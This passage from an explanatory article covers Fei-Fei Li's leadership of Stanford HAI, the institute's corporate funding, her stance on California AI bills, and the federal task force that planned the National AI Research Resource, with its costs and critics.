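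Rumman Chowdhury, then Accenture's head of responsible AI, told Quartz that a movement for "human-centric AI" had suddenly appeared once the issue began to affect people's finances in Silicon Valley. She feared that it would erase the women, especially women of colour, who had worked on these problems for years. Li's op-ed gives her some support, since it mentions bias against underrepresented groups but names none of the researchers who had exposed it. The institute did invite Kate Crawford, a critic of the industry, to speak at its launch, where she said that AI had "no review processes" like those in social science. In 2021 Stanford HAI began a trial of an Ethics and Society Review for its grants, which partly addressed Crawford's criticism.

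### Corporate money and independence

Technology executives and investors dominated the institute's first advisory council. Hoffman chaired it, and its members included Eric Schmidt and Marissa Mayer, former chief executives of Google and Yahoo. Quartz reported that the institute hoped to raise $1 billion from donors. The institute, which studies the harm AI companies may do, therefore depended partly on people who had grown rich from the industry.

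Etchemendy answered such concerns in October 2019. He said the institute would seek money from federal grants, foundations, individual donors, corporate gifts and corporate research grants so that it did not rely on any one source. He said outsiders could give advice, but none would "set our research agenda", determine the results of research or decide who could read them. He also thought technology companies deserved a fair hearing alongside their critics, because their decisions would shape AI's effects the most.

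The terms for the largest corporate members fit awkwardly with that promise. Stanford HAI's *HAI Founding Members Program* offers a "$5M annual membership" with a three-year term. Each member gets $1.155 million a year to spend on research and other activities at Stanford that are "aligned with our members' AI and ML priorities". If the $5 million is a yearly price, members direct 23% of what they pay. If it covers all three years, they direct 69%. Professors can decline to take part, and the terms don't let a company suppress results. But a company still influences research when it helps choose the questions.

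The institute has also not achieved the broad mix of funding that Etchemendy described. Gifts and other income made up 83.5% of the $36.2 million it received in 2024–25, while sponsored research brought in about 4%. The accounts do not separate companies from other donors. Stanford HAI also reported securing $22 million through its industry programmes that year, some of which may be pledges for later years. The institute still does work that companies may dislike, such as grading AI developers on transparency, so its funders have not silenced it. It is harder to know which projects researchers never proposed because no company would have paid for them.

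### Li's policy positions as co-director

Li has generally favoured public investment and education over broad restrictions on AI. In *AI Is a Tool, and Its Values Are Human Values*, a 2024 interview in Issues in Science and Technology, she said that by policy she did not mean "regulation exclusively", though she wanted rules to address harm in areas such as health care and finance. She also wanted public bodies to test AI. She said people trust ibuprofen without knowing how it works because public and private researchers have studied it, and that AI needed similar scrutiny. Her main proposal was a national research cloud, which the institute had campaigned for since 2019.

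In August 2024, while also running World Labs, Li made her most disputed intervention, a Fortune article opposing California's SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to guard against catastrophic harm and made them liable for some failures. Li argued that it would punish developers for other people's misuse and discourage them from releasing open models, which universities and small companies rely on. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September and asked Li to help lead an expert group on the subject.

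Stanford HAI researchers contributed to the group's June 2025 report, which the institute describes as a reference point in the debates that led to SB 53. That state law, passed later that year, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Li's worry about universities predated her company and was consistent with her campaign for public computing. But as head of an AI start-up, she also had a commercial interest in how strictly California regulated the industry.

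### New leadership and the 2026 merger

Li went on partial leave from Stanford in January 2024 to build World Labs. She kept her title as co-director, and Stanford HAI's staff page still listed Landay as acting co-director in February 2025. The 2024–25 annual report lists Li, Landay and Etchemendy as co-directors, without the word "acting".

On 4 May 2026 Stanford merged the institute with Stanford Data Science, an initiative founded in 2018 that ran research centres and a supercomputer called Marlowe. The combined body kept the name Stanford HAI, and Landay became its sole director. In Stanford HAI's *Why Stanford Is Restructuring For AI’s Next Era* (2026), he said AI had changed life faster than the founders expected and left less time to shape it. He wanted teams of 20 to 30 people, including professional engineers, to take on work too large for a traditional laboratory of about five.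 They would need large datasets and computing power, which Stanford Data Science could help provide.

Li no longer runs the institute, but she has the titles of founding director and senior fellow, and chairs the advisory council with John Hennessy, a former president of Stanford. Hennessy said the council would offer an outside view and help find money. Li also advises Stanford's president, Jonathan Levin, on AI across the university, including research, teaching and partnerships.

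Li's job at AMD does not appear to have changed any of these roles. In late November 2026 Stanford HAI's website still listed her as founding director, council co-chair, presidential adviser and professor. At AMD she reports to the chief executive, Lisa Su (Dina, 2026, *AI is hobbled in efficiency*). The AMD job does create a conflict of interest, because Li said in May that Stanford had to provide the infrastructure that serious AI research demands, and AMD sells processors for that purpose. Stanford could reduce the problem by keeping her out of decisions about which computers to buy.

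## The task force on a National AI Research Resource

From 2021 to 2023, Li sat on a federal task force that planned the kind of public computing facility she and Stanford HAI had campaigned for.

### The shortage of compute and data

Training a large AI model takes a great deal of data and specialised chips, often thousands of them running for weeks. The biggest technology companies have both. Even Stanford, one of the richest universities in the world, has only 248 Nvidia H100 chips in its Marlowe cluster. At an assumed $40,000 each, they would cost about $10 million. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta plan to spend nearly $700 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, most of it for AI, according to a CNBC figure repeated by the Miami Herald. At that rate, they would spend the price of Marlowe's chips in under eight minutes.

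This comparison exaggerates the gap in research, because the companies use much of their equipment to serve customers. But *Expanding Academia’s Role in Public Sector AI* (Klyman, Bao and colleagues, 2024), a Stanford HAI brief that Li co-wrote, also put industry's advantage in compute at more than a thousandfold. Companies produced over 90% of notable AI models in 2025, according to AI Index figures in the newsletter *The Antibiotic Warning*.

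A professor who cannot afford to train such a model can still study one that a company has released, but the company decides what to release. Professors can also accept money or computing time from companies, but corporate labs may then influence which projects the professors take on, as David Harris, a former research manager at Meta, said in an ITPro Today article.

### From a research cloud to a task force

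The institute proposed a National Research Cloud, which would give academic and non-profit researchers computing power and access to government datasets. During 2020 it led a coalition of 22 universities that worked with members of both parties in Congress, according to Stanford HAI's *National Research Cloud*. This led to a section of the National AI Initiative Act, which became law on 1 January 2021 as part of the annual defence bill. Congress told the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's academic research, to form a task force with the White House science office, but did not create the cloud itself. The task force would judge whether a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) was feasible and advisable, and propose how to build one.

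The White House named the 12 members in June 2021, with four from each of three sectors:

- **Government:** Lynne Parker (White House science office), Erwin Gianchandani (NSF), Frederick Streitz (Department of Energy) and Elham Tabassi (National Institute of Standards and Technology)
- **Universities:** Li, Julia Lane (New York University), Michael Norman (University of California, San Diego) and Dan Stanzione (University of Texas at Austin)
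- **Private organisations:** Daniela Braga (the data company DefinedCrowd), Mark Dean (retired, formerly of IBM and the University of Tennessee), Oren Etzioni (Allen Institute for AI) and Andrew Moore (Google)

Parker and Gianchandani were the first co-chairs. Manish Parashar of NSF replaced Gianchandani in October 2021, and Tess DeBlanc-Knowles of the White House replaced Parker in August 2022. Li was an ordinary member, as was Moore, who had succeeded her as head of AI at Google Cloud.

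The task force was a federal advisory committee. It could take evidence and make recommendations, but it had no money to build anything and could not require an agency to act. It held 11 public meetings and consulted 65 experts over 18 months.

A majority of members voted to approve the final report, according to Nextgov's *AI Research Task Force Votes to Send Final Report to Congress, President*, which gives no tally and names no dissenter. According to the report, the task force chose NSF to house the resource "by majority opinion", which suggests that at least one member disagreed. It is unclear how Li voted on either question. The report presents its recommendations as the group's and does not identify which came from her.

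### The plan of January 2023

The NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023) set four goals: to spur innovation, increase the diversity of talent, improve capacity and advance trustworthy AI. The second goal resembles Li's argument for AI4ALL. The White House (2022) had said of the project that "it matters who is doing the AI research and development".

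The main users would be researchers, teachers and students at American universities and colleges, non-profits and government bodies, along with small companies with federal research grants. Larger companies could have limited access for work in the public interest. A lecturer who wanted about $1,000 of computing for a class would fill in a short form and get an answer within two weeks. A team with a large project would submit a full proposal to an expert panel that would meet every quarter. Federal agencies could also attach computing credits to the research grants they already gave.

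Several bodies would share control. Senior officials from the agencies involved would form a steering committee to set strategy and choose suppliers. NSF would fund and oversee an independent, non-government organisation that ran the service from day to day. Boards on science, technology and ethics would advise this operator, along with a committee of users that would give researchers a say. An outside evaluator would check the results. The task force thought that control by one agency would be clearer but would neglect researchers supported by other agencies.

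The privacy safeguards would depend on what data a project used. Open data would sit in one zone and sensitive data in another with stricter controls. A team studying hospital records, for example, would need approval for the project, and its members would have to sign security agreements. They would work inside a secure system, on data protected against attempts to identify patients, and the operator would check any results before they left the system. All users would take yearly training on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. The ethics board would help set the criteria for judging research proposals. The operator would quarantine datasets with legal or discriminatory problems and keep an archive of withdrawn datasets so that researchers could study their biases.

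The task force put the cost at $2.6 billion over six years:

| Purpose | Year 1 | Each later year | Six-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing, data, software and training from suppliers | $375 million | $375 million | $2.25 billion |
| The operator | $70 million | $60 million | $370 million |
| Outside evaluation | $5 million | $5 million | $30 million |
| Total | $450 million | $440 million | $2.65 billion, given as about $2.6 billion |

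Suppliers would join in three $750 million rounds, two years apart, and each would serve for up to six years, so that the equipment would not all age at once.

At full strength, the resource could give 150,000 people 1,000 hours each on a group of four chips. That would take about 68,000 chips running continuously, far more than any university owns but only a fifth of the 350,000 that Sumability's *As Big Tech Dominates AI, Academics Face Widening Resource and Talent Gaps* attributes to Meta. It could instead serve half as many people and let up to 120 teams a year work on problems the size of GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020. The plan would have opened AI research to many more people but would not have let universities keep up with the leading companies.

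### Would it strengthen the same companies?

The main objection came in a submission of 1 October 2021, while the task force was still gathering evidence. The AI Now Institute and Data & Society (2021), two research organisations that study the social effects of technology, urged the task force to recommend against shared computing altogether. Meredith Whittaker, who had helped lead the Maven protest at Google, co-founded AI Now.

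In their submission, the two organisations argued that, for years to come, only the large technology companies could supply computing on the proposed scale. The government would have to rent it from them, and researchers would come to depend on their software as well as their machines. A programme meant to counter these companies' power would pay them and make them harder to regulate. The organisations wanted the money to go instead to neglected fields, including research by lawyers, historians and community groups, which needs little computing. They also wanted a pause until the government had settled how to protect the personal data it would share.

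There was good evidence that supporters of the idea had commercial clouds in mind. The submission quoted Li's co-director, John Etchemendy, who had told *Science* that building "a facility like a supercomputer center" would be "a huge mistake" because it would soon be obsolete. Another prominent supporter was a national commission on AI chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive who sat on Stanford HAI's advisory council.

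The task force answered mainly through its rules for suppliers. It proposed a mix of commercial clouds and machines at universities and national laboratories, with at least 18 suppliers once the resource was fully running. No supplier could receive an award of more than $200 million. The plan clearly departed from Etchemendy's position, since it would pay for new public machines. But it also called for "one or more public cloud contracts" and suggested building on existing programmes, which bought from Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

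These rules address the financial part of the objection fairly well. Even if the four largest companies had received the whole $375 million a year for suppliers, it would have been tiny compared with their spending. The submission also understated public computing, since universities and national laboratories already ran supercomputers. The objection about dependence is harder to dismiss. Students who learn on one company's system may keep using it, and a researcher who relies on a company's donated computing has a reason not to offend the donor. Limiting the size of awards doesn't solve either problem. The task force could have gone further by reserving publicly owned machines for research on the companies' products.

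The submission was also right that the task force had no member from a civil rights group. The final report proposed places for such groups on advisory boards, but by then the main decision, to build shared computing, had been made without them.

### The pilot, the bills and the money

The task force had suggested a pilot to support researchers until the full resource opened. The NSF began one in January 2024 and planned to run it for two years (Axios, 2024). Congress had still not funded the full plan when that period ended, so the pilot continued. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the pilot had connected about 900 research teams and educators with computing, data or other tools by September 2026. The NSF counted more than 25 private partners, including major technology companies.

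The CREATE AI Act would put NAIRR into law. The House Science Committee approved a first version in September 2024, but it lapsed when that Congress ended. The committee says it passed a new version, H.R. 2385, by 29 votes to 0 in June 2026. The bill then needed approval from the full House and the Senate. The unanimous vote shows support in both parties, but the law would not by itself fund NAIRR, because Congress decides funding separately.

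NSF has started to make the pilot permanent. On 1 September 2026 the San Diego Supercomputer Center announced a five-year, $35 million award to run a NAIRR Operations Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The centre will build a single website for users, coordinate suppliers and provide training. The award does not cover research or the purchase of infrastructure, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. Both host universities had a member on the task force, and Stanzione runs the Texas centre. They were also obvious candidates because both have long run computers for researchers across the country.

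The award comes to $7 million a year, less than an eighth of what the task force wanted for the operator. Other programmes fund the machines. Bennet (2026) reported in *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure* that NSF would first support ten regional hubs. NSF is also putting $457 million over ten years into a large computing facility in Austin, which Stanzione expects NAIRR's users to need.

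Kothari, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Building the AI-Forward Research University*, call the Austin project the largest academic computing commitment in American history, and compare its cost with what one big cloud company spends in "a matter of weeks". That comparison understates the gap. The four companies plan to spend an average of about $175 billion each in 2026, so one of them would spend $457 million in about a day. Public computing for AI research has grown since Li joined the task force, but private computing has grown much faster.

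### Li's case for public investment

Li has continued to argue for public money since the task force finished. In May 2025, when the Trump administration was targeting billions of dollars in university grants, she warned against cutting research funds and student visas. She argued that almost all the classic knowledge of AI "came from academic research", Jones (2025) reported in *Fei-Fei Li, ‘godmother of AI,’ points to risks of cuts*. According to Stanford HAI, she and seven Stanford colleagues asked the White House science office that December to support "team science", a new model for academic research that uses AI.

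In June 2026 Li told Scientific American that compute, data and talent were "rapidly being concentrated in private sectors". She welcomed the technology that companies were producing but said the trend was "not sustainable in the long term". She said that federal investment in science had not increased for many years, and that basic research trains people and makes later inventions possible.

The history partly supports Li. Universities produced many of the ideas behind modern AI, and companies have less reason to fund work that may take decades to become useful. But that history does not show how much computing universities need now. Li's ImageNet project mattered because of its data and the contest built around it, and plenty of useful research still runs on a few chips. The need is clearest where scholars have to train or test large models themselves, for example to check a company's claims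 about safety. Li's earlier point that AI needs public scrutiny, as ibuprofen does, is a better argument for NAIRR than the history of AI.

Public computing would also do little about talent, the third item on Li's list. About 70% of new AI PhDs go into industry, according to Sumability, which cites high salaries as a cause. Better computers might persuade some of them to stay in academia, but NAIRR was never meant to match company pay. Li was running a private AI company when she gave the interview.
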